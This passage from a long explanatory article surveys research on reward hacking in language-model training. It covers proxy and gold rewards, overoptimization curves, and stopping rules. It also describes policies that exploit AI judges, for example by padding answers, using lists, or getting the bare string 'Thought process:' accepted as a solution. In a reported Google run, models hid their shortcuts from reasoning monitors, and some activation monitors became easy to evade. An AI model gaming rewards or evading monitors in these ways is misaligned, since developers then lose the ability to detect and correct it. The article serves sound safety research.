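Ensembles with different pretraining runs worked best. In best-of-n summarization with the largest proxies, the optimized summaries beat the base policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. But Eisenstein and colleagues also found five exploits that even the more diverse ensembles failed to prevent:

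- The assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- The same summaries copied much longer stretches of the original post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

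Every member of an ensemble rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores didn't help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about borderline cases but can be confidently wrong in the same way about outputs far from their training data, which optimization pushes the policy to produce. Agreement among the members is therefore weakest as evidence about the outputs that optimization favors.

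The choice of evaluator also affected the results. The large reward model used as the gold standard was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. When the team also evaluated with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen this data, they found more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from the base policy. PaLM 2 has its own biases, so its ratings can be wrong too. But if the two evaluators give different results on whether a policy has got worse, the one that shares its training data with the proxy is less credible.

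Newer ensemble designs need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which the members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers. It also cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles, whose members each have their own small set of added weights, resisted reward hacking better. This fits the formula, since members that share more of a network are likely to share more of its errors. AI judges built on one base model have the same problem, so their unanimous verdict may provide little more evidence than one judge's verdict.

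### Training against the evidence

Even an accurate and independent gold standard can no longer be trusted once the policy trains against it, because training then favors outputs that exploit its errors. A recent example from Google involves written reasoning. Many models reason in text before they answer, and developers monitor this text for statements such as "I'll just make the test pass," which reveal exploits that would be hard to see in the answer alone.

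Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. In the results, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

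Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the number of telltale features did. Then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which 11 went unmentioned in the model's reasoning, there were 126 at the end, of which 46 went unmentioned. The number mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80 while the total rose, so a developer who relied on the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

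In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Both runs were small, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Google could detect the problem only because it also had evidence from the solutions.

*Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Google's policy from the same report. Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, but it uses what they find to repair flaws in its training environments. Repairing a flaw is much safer than adding a penalty, because it removes the opportunity for a shortcut instead of rewarding the model for hiding it. But it still involves some selection, because if developers fix only the flaws that the monitor notices, the remaining shortcuts will increasingly be ones that it misses.

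Using the gold standard to choose among finished policies also optimizes against it, just as reusing a test set to choose among proxies does. OpenAI tests candidate updates on users before release, so users' immediate approval influences which model they get even when it isn't part of the reward. Choosing the best of 20 policies is weak optimization compared with thousands of training steps, but the effect accumulates over many rounds of development. The simplest protection is to have a separate group of judges evaluate only the final policy, and to replace them if their verdict leads to more training.

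### Better judges

Giving experts more time is the most direct remedy. In the question-answering task, readers with no time limit set the correct answers, which revealed the hurried evaluators' errors. But at half an hour each, the 4,900 comparisons needed to detect a true win rate of 52% would take 2,450 hours of expert work, compared with 150 hours for the whole human study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues.

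Giving people more time to label the training data isn't enough on its own. The task-specific reward model in that study learned from people who judged arguments without a time limit, but the policy trained on it still misled later evaluators. A reward model can be wrong about new outputs even if its training labels are excellent.

It is cheaper to have ordinary raters judge every output and experts recheck a random sample. The sample should include outputs from both the base policy and the optimized policy, to show whether the raters' errors have changed. In the programming task, the raters' error rate rose by 14.4 percentage points. Rechecking 250 independent programs from each policy would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 23 points for that rise, enough to show that the raters had become less reliable. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point rise, experts would have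 to recheck nearly 4,000 programs from each policy.

Some tasks have outcomes that become known later, such as whether a weather forecast was right or a repaired program kept working. How persuasive an answer sounds doesn't affect these outcomes, so judging answers by them is less likely to repeat the raters' errors. However, outcomes may take months to arrive, and many tasks, such as giving advice on a difficult conversation, never produce a clear outcome. An objective check can also be incomplete. The two easy tests in the programming task were objective, but the trained policy learned to pass them without solving the problems.

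Developers can still use tasks with known outcomes, such as writing programs, to test raters who will judge other tasks. If a policy convinces the raters that its faulty programs work, there is little reason to trust their judgment of its legal advice. Spotting the faulty programs is weaker evidence that they can judge legal advice well, because legal advice can't be run to expose any errors.

AI systems can also help raters, for example by breaking a task into smaller parts, writing tests, criticizing an answer, or debating it with another AI. Wen, Zhong and colleagues note that researchers had tested most of these methods without checking whether they help against subtle, misleading errors. An assistant built on the same base model as the proxy may overlook the same errors as the proxy, as members of an ensemble do, and its confident criticism could then make the raters less careful.

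The same study tested a method that examines a model's internal activations for signs that its output is wrong. The method had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared (an AUROC of 99.3%, where 50% is chance). It did little better than chance on programs from the policy trained to pass easy tests, even after the team had tried to improve it. A tool that catches planted errors may therefore miss the ones that optimization produces, so developers need to test it on outputs from optimized policies whose errors they have already found by other means.

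## What does the gap between proxy and gold reveal as optimization proceeds?

A held-out evaluation measures a policy at one optimization strength. Developers with a gold standard they trust can repeat the measurement as optimization proceeds and check whether gains in proxy reward still bring gains in gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues used this method to find the point where gold reward began to fall. Predicting a fall from early measurements is harder.

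### How to draw the curves

In reinforcement learning, developers save checkpoints of the policy at regular intervals. Each checkpoint answers the same held-out prompts, and both the proxy and the gold standard score the answers. Developers then plot the average proxy and gold scores against training steps or KL divergence.

Best-of-n is cheaper because it involves no training. Developers draw a large pool of N responses to each prompt and score every response once under both rewards. If they rank the pool by proxy score, the response in place i from the bottom wins a random draw of n with probability

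C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold reward at n, so a single pool yields the whole curve up to n = N, although the estimate gets noisy near the end.

The two rewards also need a common scale. Gao and colleagues subtracted the base policy's average from each reward, so that both curves start at zero, and rescaled each proxy to best fit the gold model's preferences. Raychev and colleagues fitted their proxy and gold Elo ratings separately, so the direction of each curve is meaningful but the distance between them is not.

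Even when proxy and gold rewards share a common scale, a widening gap doesn't necessarily mean overoptimization. In the bell-curve model with equal variances, the gold gain is always half the proxy gain, so the gap keeps widening while the policy is still improving. The slope is more useful than the gap because it measures how much gold reward changed with the most recent increase in proxy reward.

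### The curves that Gao and colleagues found

Their 6-billion-parameter gold model scored pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions and always labeled the higher-scoring response as better. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way and held out a tenth. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against these proxies using best-of-n and PPO. The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods.

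Simple formulas fitted the gold curves well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence,

best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues link α to the regressional effect, because proxy scores rose roughly linearly with d while gold scores initially rose more slowly. They link β mainly to the extremal effect. β fell smoothly as proxies got larger, so larger proxies could withstand more optimization.

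The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / 2β

with a gain of α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

with a gain of βd.

Some other results were less expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

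The curves are also averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different, so a developer who watched only a handful would have had trouble seeing any pattern. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" with n = 10, which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it picked a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000 it picked a description of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

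### A curve that hides its own peak

Suppose a proxy has α = 1 and β = 0.2 under best-of-n. At n = 16, the KL divergence is about 1.84 nats and d is about 1.35, so the gold gain is 1.35 × (1 − 0.27), or about 0.99. The peak is at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about n = 1,400, with a gain of 1.25. The gain returns to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats. (Best-of-n would need about 200 billion draws to get there.)

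A developer who stops measuring at n = 16 has only seen the gold reward rise. The curve bends, but the reward could still either fall or keep rising after that point. The formula 1.84 × (1 − e^(−0.568d)), for instance, gives the same gains at n = 4 and n = 16 and never falls.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain, curve with a peak | Gold gain, curve that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
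| 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 1.53 |

Up to n = 16, the two curves never differ by more than 0.006. If gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, telling the curves apart at n = 2, where they differ most in this range, would take about 250,000 gold scores. At n = 60,000, where they differ by 0.37, about 60 would be enough. A developer can therefore predict a fall from the early data only if they already have good reason to believe in a particular formula.

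### How far the formulas can be trusted

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted their new results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats) well. This is more convincing than a good fit to old data, because they couldn't have adjusted the formula to suit results they hadn't seen. But the extrapolation is fairly short, since d grew only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

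The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had chosen the formula after looking at complete runs. The formula also implies an infinite slope at the start, so it can't be right near there. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, so the gap is harder to forecast than the gold reward.

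Forecasts of the peak's location are also more sensitive to errors in the estimated coefficients under reinforcement learning, because the location depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats. A developer who estimated β as 0.45 would expect the peak at 11.5 nats. But the curve is flat near its top, so stopping at 11.5 nats would lose only about 3% of the peak gain.

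Gao and colleagues warned that the pattern may also break once policies can manipulate the proxy. If a policy learned to fool its judge halfway through a run, the results could abruptly depart from the fitted curve, with no sign of the change in the earlier points.

Gold reward can recover after it starts to fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that for any bounded gold reward, the best-of-n curve either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once, but this does not hold for every bounded gold reward. Suppose a response is worth 1 if its proxy score is between the 80th and 99th percentiles or in the top 1 in 100,000, and 0 otherwise. The average gold reward is then 0.19 at n = 1, about 0.8 at n = 15, 0.01 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 1 million, so the curve turns twice. The theorem's conclusion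 does hold if the gold reward, as a function of the proxy score, turns no more than once. That is plausible for many proxies, but a developer who wants to rely on it would have to check.

### KL divergence doesn't carry over between optimizers

A developer can't save compute by finding the peak in gold reward with best-of-n and then stopping a reinforcement learning run at the same KL divergence, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, whereas in the PPO runs that Gao and colleagues did without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning can also increase KL divergence through changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, such as swapping one harmless phrase for another.

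Best-of-n and PPO looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead. PPO still began with a larger gap and reached a higher peak, so the best-of-n curve is only a rough guide to PPO's. Capping the proxy reward does not solve the problem either. In an experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), one method held the proxy reward close to a chosen threshold, but the gold reward kept changing.

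### The same hump without a reward model

DPO and similar methods train the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Developers therefore have no separate proxy score to plot, but they can still track the gold reward against KL divergence.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, for overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven settings for how far the policy could move from its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. When the policy could move far, it often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.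 The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula. The two formulas can give very different predictions at larger d, so although this is good evidence that win rates rise and then fall, it is little reason to trust either formula as a forecast.

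Rafailov and colleagues suggest that these methods decline because the training data leaves most possible responses unconstrained. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contains two comparisons, one preferring the first to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. Any policy that makes those two equally likely then minimizes the DPO loss. One such policy splits its answers evenly between them, but another almost always gives the third response, which appears in neither comparison.

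### Tests on newer models and on checkable tasks

More recent experiments have mostly confirmed that gold rewards can stall or fall while proxy scores rise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the best-of-n design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and n up to 8,192. The highest gold gain achievable with each proxy grew slowly with the number of comparisons used to train it.

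The timing of the peak is less consistent. Raychev and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge to train policies of four sizes. The two smallest peaked near the end of training, which lasted about 460 steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. Gao and colleagues found that policy size had almost no effect on the timing, although they measured timing in KL divergence and tested only two sizes. Raychev and colleagues had one run per setting, so chance may explain part of the pattern. Still, a developer who moves to a larger policy shouldn't assume that the old stopping point is safe.

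Some tasks allow an exact gold reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used rule sets that allow or block requests, such as an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, including the user's role and the destination. These give 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain decisions by citing features, and the gold reward measured how well the cited features matched the ones that determined the decision.

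The team then trained the model for 150 steps on this exact reward and on various flawed versions of it, and scored every output with the exact reward.

| Training reward | Final proxy score | Exact score before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward (two runs) | same as exact | 0.731 → 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Are the cited features enough to settle the decision? | 0.940 | 0.731 → 0.667 |
| Do the cited features include the real reasons? | 0.974 | 0.731 → 0.692 |
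| Is the decision itself right? | 1.000 | 0.731 → 0.714 |

The second and third rewards did not penalize irrelevant citations, so the policy padded its explanations with them. One late explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. The last reward failed because almost every output already stated the right decision. Nearly all outputs therefore got the same score, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy nothing to learn from.

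The final gap between proxy and exact scores was about 0.27 for the second reward and 0.29 for the last. The gaps were similar, but one proxy was training the policy into a bad habit while the other was hardly training it at all. Plotting the whole run separates the two cases, because a score that reaches its maximum in the first few steps and stays there can't guide further learning.

With 96 test cases, each score has an error of about 0.02, so the two smaller drops could be chance. Even the largest drop is only about twice the error in a difference between two scores. The loss compared with training on the exact reward is much clearer. For the second reward, Arunkumar and colleagues found this loss in all ten of their replication runs. It was more than two standard errors in seven of them, although its size varied a lot.

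The gold reward can also stay flat during optimization. In a legal-reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 as citations and legal jargon became more common, while the gold reward hovered around zero. A developer waiting for the gold reward to decline would have let this run continue to the end.

### Some failures start suddenly

The smooth curves that Gao and colleagues found may help a developer anticipate the peak in gold reward. There may be much less warning when a policy discovers a specific exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such exploits in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter policy with an AI judge's score, plus a bonus whenever an answer contained a particular shortcut, such as praising itself or using certain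 words. The judge's score without the bonus served as the gold reward.

They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the gap was large and the shortcut was common among high-scoring answers. Requiring both is sensible because the shortcut identifies the problem that the gap reveals. Hacking began in six of their eight settings, with onsets ranging from step 68 to step 478. Hacking of the bonus for certain words began at step 116 on one dataset and step 460 on another. After hacking began, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six cases. A developer who stopped checking after 400 steps without hacking would have missed it in two of the six.

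Hacking tended to start earlier when the shortcut was already correlated with good answers in the first 60 steps. This makes sense, since training on good answers then reinforces the shortcut too. But developers can check for this correlation only if they already know what the shortcut is.

The timing also varies between repeated runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 coding runs in which the policy could exploit one of two known loopholes, and recorded the onset of hacking as the point when at least half of the policy's outputs did so. A policy that hacked more often at the start didn't necessarily reach onset sooner. Even five full runs of a training recipe predicted the median onset in five further runs with an average error of about 24%.

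A simulator that tracks how likely the policy is to solve, hack or fail each training prompt reduced this to 11%. It learns from smaller reference runs how sampled outputs change those probabilities, then simulates the larger run before it happens, so comparing recipes takes much less compute. But the reference runs have to use the same pool of prompts, and someone has to be able to detect the hacking in them, so the simulator can't forecast an exploit that nobody has noticed yet.

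### From tracking to a stopping rule

The obvious use of these curves is to stop training when the gold reward stops improving. Developers compare each new checkpoint with the best so far, stop after a clear decline, and go back to the best checkpoint. They need to keep earlier checkpoints because they can see a decline only after it has happened.

Noise can make a healthy run appear to decline. If each of 20 checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a healthy run has a 64% chance of at least one. Developers can require two declines in a row or a larger drop before reacting, but they will then respond later to real declines. Noise also affects the choice of checkpoint, because the highest measured win rate tends to be an overestimate. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each win rate is based on 780 independent comparisons, the highest will be about 3 points too high on average. The chosen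 checkpoint therefore needs a new evaluation on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

Frequent gold labels are also expensive. Detecting a fall to a 45% win rate takes about 780 comparisons, so 20 checks take 15,600 comparisons, or 780 hours at three minutes each. Detecting a fall to 48% would take about 4,900 hours for the same 20 checks. A developer with a limited budget could use a cheap AI judge at every checkpoint and save the human raters for checkpoints where the judge's score flattens or the policy's style visibly changes.

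For best-of-n, the gold labels can all be collected at the start. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, takes a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores and calculates the n at which the slope of the gold curve is zero. They tested it with small proxies and a larger reward model as the gold standard. It found the peak in gold reward where there was one. Where the proxy was at odds with the gold standard throughout, the best choice was to use the base policy unchanged. The method needs gold scores for responses near the top of the proxy's range, so it can't predict a peak beyond the data.

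*EvalStop* (2026) tests a rule that automatically stops a run based on its downstream evaluation scores. In simulation, 98% of the rule's stops were justified, and it wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. Real scores may be noisier, and these figures don't yet show how the rule would perform in practice.

A stopping rule limits the damage from a poor proxy but doesn't improve the proxy. In the worked example, stopping at the peak gives a gold gain of 1.25. If gold scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the best of 1,400 responses by gold score would gain about 3.3, so even a perfectly timed stop achieves less than 40% of the possible gain. To gain more, the developer has to improve the proxy, for example by retraining it on the new policy's outputs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this retraining reduces overoptimization.

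### Warning signs that need no gold labels

Because gold labels cost so much, researchers have looked for signs of overoptimization that they can compute at every step. Ordinary training statistics don't seem to be enough. Rafailov and colleagues found little relationship between training loss and win rate, and for models of a given size, the accuracy of the policy's implicit preferences predicted win rate no better.

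Some methods look for unusual responses. The reward model turns each response into a list of numbers before scoring it, and a response whose numbers are far from those of typical base-policy responses may be an exploit. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced this check for a specially designed reward model, and most of the responses that GPT-4 judged overoptimized were outliers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) replaced inspection of a plot with a distance that developers can calculate during training. These methods can also flag real improvements, which are unusual for the base policy too, and may miss exploits whose numbers are typical.

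Other methods examine the policy's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) measures "energy loss" in the policy's final layer and finds that an excessive rise often coincides with reward hacking. But energy loss rose after training in every model and dataset tested, so a developer needs gold labels to tell how large a rise is excessive.

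Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained a monitor to distinguish the activations of a normal model from those of a model trained on examples of reward hacking, then tested it on models whose training data contained 5% to 90% such examples. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers, the monitor's F1 score, which combines missed hacks and false alarms, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The lowest score was for a model trained with only 5% hacking examples, the case closest to what an early warning has to catch.

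These models learned to hack by imitating examples, not by optimizing a proxy. The difference may matter a lot, because the activation-based detector that Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested worked on planted errors but not on errors that came from optimization. Training can also unintentionally make a monitor less effective. In early experiments for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), simple activation monitors became easy to evade as the policy's responses got longer.

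A monitor that needs no examples of hacking might generalize better. *Breaking Bad* (2026) studies an internal state that is associated with a task going badly and precedes hacking. Monitoring this state could warn of exploits nobody has seen before, but it would probably miss a policy that pads its answers while the task seems to be going well.

For now, these signals are most useful for deciding which answers should get gold labels. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are exploits, and a monitor flags 90% of the exploits and 5% of the other answers. Among 1,000 answers it would flag about 59, and experts who read only those would find nine of the ten exploits. If training produced a new kind of exploit that the monitor couldn't detect, the number of flagged answers would hardly change, so the experts should also judge some answers chosen at random.

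## What does a deliberate search for the proxy's errors add?

A tester can look for exploits before training starts instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample or on a gold-reward curve. The tester tries to produce outputs that the proxy scores highly and the gold standard scores poorly. This can uncover errors that almost never appear in ordinary sampling.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, sampled 174,760 answers to math problems from a small language model and checked them for 14 known kinds of answer that fool AI judges. Only 19 answers, about one in 9,200, were of these kinds. But one of the judges they tested, though 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, accepted the words "Thought process:" alone as a correct solution to 61% of problems.

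Searches for errors in automatic graders often find them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites two recent audits. One found 219 distinct flaws in ten benchmarks for AI agents, and the other found that 16% of 1,968 tasks were exploitable.

### The policy's own outputs, or any text at all

One way to search is to draw many responses from the policy and apply the gold standard to those that the proxy accepts. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this for a proxy made of software tests. MBPP, a collection of short programming problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about 105 others. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the base policy and flagged those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The policy then trained on the original tests. The problems with the most flagged programs were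 also the ones where training rewarded the most programs that failed the extra tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80. (Some of those programs failed because of quirks in the extra tests. Zhang confirmed real bugs in about 48% of them.)

The policy already produces any exploit found this way, so training can reinforce it from the first step. But this kind of search misses exploits that the policy will produce only after training has changed it.

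The alternative is to search over any text, for example by changing a response word by word and keeping the changes that raise its score. This can find exploits that the policy would never write by chance, including many that it would never learn to write. Some methods fall between these approaches. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a separate "Hacker" policy to find exploits, with a KL penalty that keeps its text plausible.

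### A policy trained to find errors

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) present Adv-RM, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to write responses that the target reward model rates highly and another reward model rates poorly. The other reward model replaces human judges during the search because people couldn't rate every attempt.

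Disagreement between two reward models is a useful signal only when it is large. Among the base policy's responses, disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold reward (−0.05). Among the responses that Adv-RM found, those with greater disagreement tended to have a lower gold reward (a correlation of −0.70).

The team tested Adv-RM on three large reward models that did well on RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the target reward model scored one response higher and the judges preferred the other. The table gives success rates according to four human annotators, who judged 50 pairs for each method.

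| Target reward model | Adv-RM | Ordinary over-optimization | Swapping words for synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The over-optimization column comes from a policy trained on the reward model for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Annotators judged most of its responses to be no worse. In all three reward models, Adv-RM therefore found serious errors that a fairly long ordinary training run had mostly not exploited.

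The errors also differed between reward models. The largest gave high scores to responses without punctuation, and the smallest to responses that only repeated the prompt. Exploits of the Skywork model worked only weakly on the two Nemotron models, and exploits of one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. A list of known exploits for one reward model is therefore a poor test of another.

The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. For the 70-billion-parameter target, the human annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks, but one AI judge, Llama 405B, confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the exploits may fool AI judges too. A tester who relied on Llama 405B would have thought this reward model was fairly robust.

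Adv-RM searches among responses that a language model would write, but reward models can also fail on stranger inputs. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found meaningless text that a top-ranked reward model scored above good reference answers.

### Training on the errors found

Bukharin and colleagues then used the exploits to improve smaller, 8-billion-parameter reward models. They paired about 1,000 exploits with ordinary responses, labeled the ordinary response in each pair as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch with these pairs added to its data. They repeated the search on the new reward model and retrained once more.

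Policies trained against the resulting reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against conventional ones. In a simulated setting with a known gold reward, the peak gold reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that gold reward declined later and less. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training. Adding many more than 1,000 exploits made the results worse, perhaps because the exploits resembled one another.

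The score on RewardBench hardly changed, from 83.3 to 84.0. A developer who compared the old and new reward models on the benchmark would have missed most of the improvement.

After two rounds, Adv-RM's search no longer found exploits. This doesn't show that none remained, because the reward model had trained on the output of that same search. A fair test would use a different search, or at least a different reward model for comparison. Adv-RM also can't find errors that both of its reward models share, such as the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found in the ensembles they tested.

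### Changing the format while keeping the content

Format preferences are easier to test directly. The Evaluator Stress Test, which Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) describe in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, starts from a response and creates five versions with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. Automatic checks verify that the meaning has stayed the same, and the length may change by at most 5%. The test also creates five versions that keep the format but paraphrase the content or reduce it to its key information. It then calculates

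format share = format drop / (format drop + content drop)

where each drop is the original's proxy score minus the average score of the five changed versions. A share above 0.6 counts as a sign of exploitation.

In one of the paper's examples, a repetitive summary full of bullet points got 8.2 out of 10 from an AI judge and 5.1 from people. Changing its format lowered the judge's score by 0.31, while changing its content raised it by 0.12, for a net drop of 0.19. The format share was therefore 0.31/0.19, or about 1.6. A clear summary got 8.1 from the judge and 7.9 from people. Its score dropped by 0.08 when the format changed and 0.15 when the content changed, giving a format share of 0.35. The measure's weakness is that a good paraphrase shouldn't lower a good answer's score much, so even a slight preference for headers could push an honest answer's format share over the threshold.

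The same idea applies to simulated robots and games. If a small change in the simulator's physics makes a high score disappear, the policy was probably exploiting a bug.

On 2,156 reinforcement learning episodes labeled by experts, the method combined six detectors and had a precision of 78.4% (the share of its alarms that were correct) and a recall of 81.7% (the share of exploits it caught). On 1,200 language model cases, it combined three detectors, and the paper's headline figures are 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall. Those figures match the paper's results for summarization with GPT-4 as the judge, but its other tables give 71.7% and 75.2% for all tasks together.

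Akter and colleagues also measured what the format test misses when used alone. They assembled 150 examples of each of three exploits that don't depend on format.

| Kind of exploit | Caught by the format test alone | Caught by all detectors together |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76% | 79% |
| Confident false statements | 14% | 72% |
| Sycophantic agreement | 12% | 71% |
| Invented citations | 18% | 75% |

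An answer that cites an invented medical study scores the same whether it is written as a list or a paragraph, so the format test misses the error. The combined method does better because another of its detectors tracks whether the judge still agrees with people, which is similar to tracking the proxy-gold gap. The format test is therefore a good check for a suspected preference, but a clean result is almost no evidence against other kinds of error.

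### Exploits that training may never reach

If a search finds an exploit, the proxy has a real flaw, but the planned optimizer may never come across it. The exploit can score far above the policy's usual responses. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a study of KL penalties and heavy-tailed reward errors, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran an automated search for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with about −0.33 for an average response from the base policy, Llama 2 Chat.

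The logarithm of that text's probability under the base policy was about −1,340, which corresponds to one chance in 10^582. If a policy used it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the base policy, then

KL ≈ 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13 nats

reward gain ≈ 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33) ≈ 0.026

By the usual formula, best-of-n would need about 1.7 million draws to move that far, and it would gain much more reward in doing so. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, using the text raises the objective only if β is below about 0.002. Without the penalty, this limit doesn't apply, but the policy still has to produce the text before training can reinforce it.

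However, this calculation is about one exact text, and the flaw behind it may be much easier to reach. If the reward model overrates a whole family of similar texts, the relevant probability is that of the whole family. Raising a family's probability from one in a million to 1% takes only about 0.08 nats. A tester who finds a strange exploit should therefore look for more natural versions before dismissing it. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't search every possible sequence, so a stronger search might have found a text with a much higher score.

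### Predicting which exploit comes first

For exploits that the policy already produces, testers can estimate which one training will find first. Lyu and colleagues use a measure they call exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step:

exposure = responses per step × share that contain the exploit × share of those that the judge accepts

The runs used 256 responses per step. An exploit that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1 successes per step. One that appears in 0.3% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7, although an audit of the judge alone would rank it as the worse flaw.

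Exploits occurred naturally too rarely for training to find any, so the team added the 14 known kinds to the policy's fine-tuning data in varying amounts, then trained the policy with GRPO against seven AI judges. The policy began to exploit its judge in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure. It was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two.

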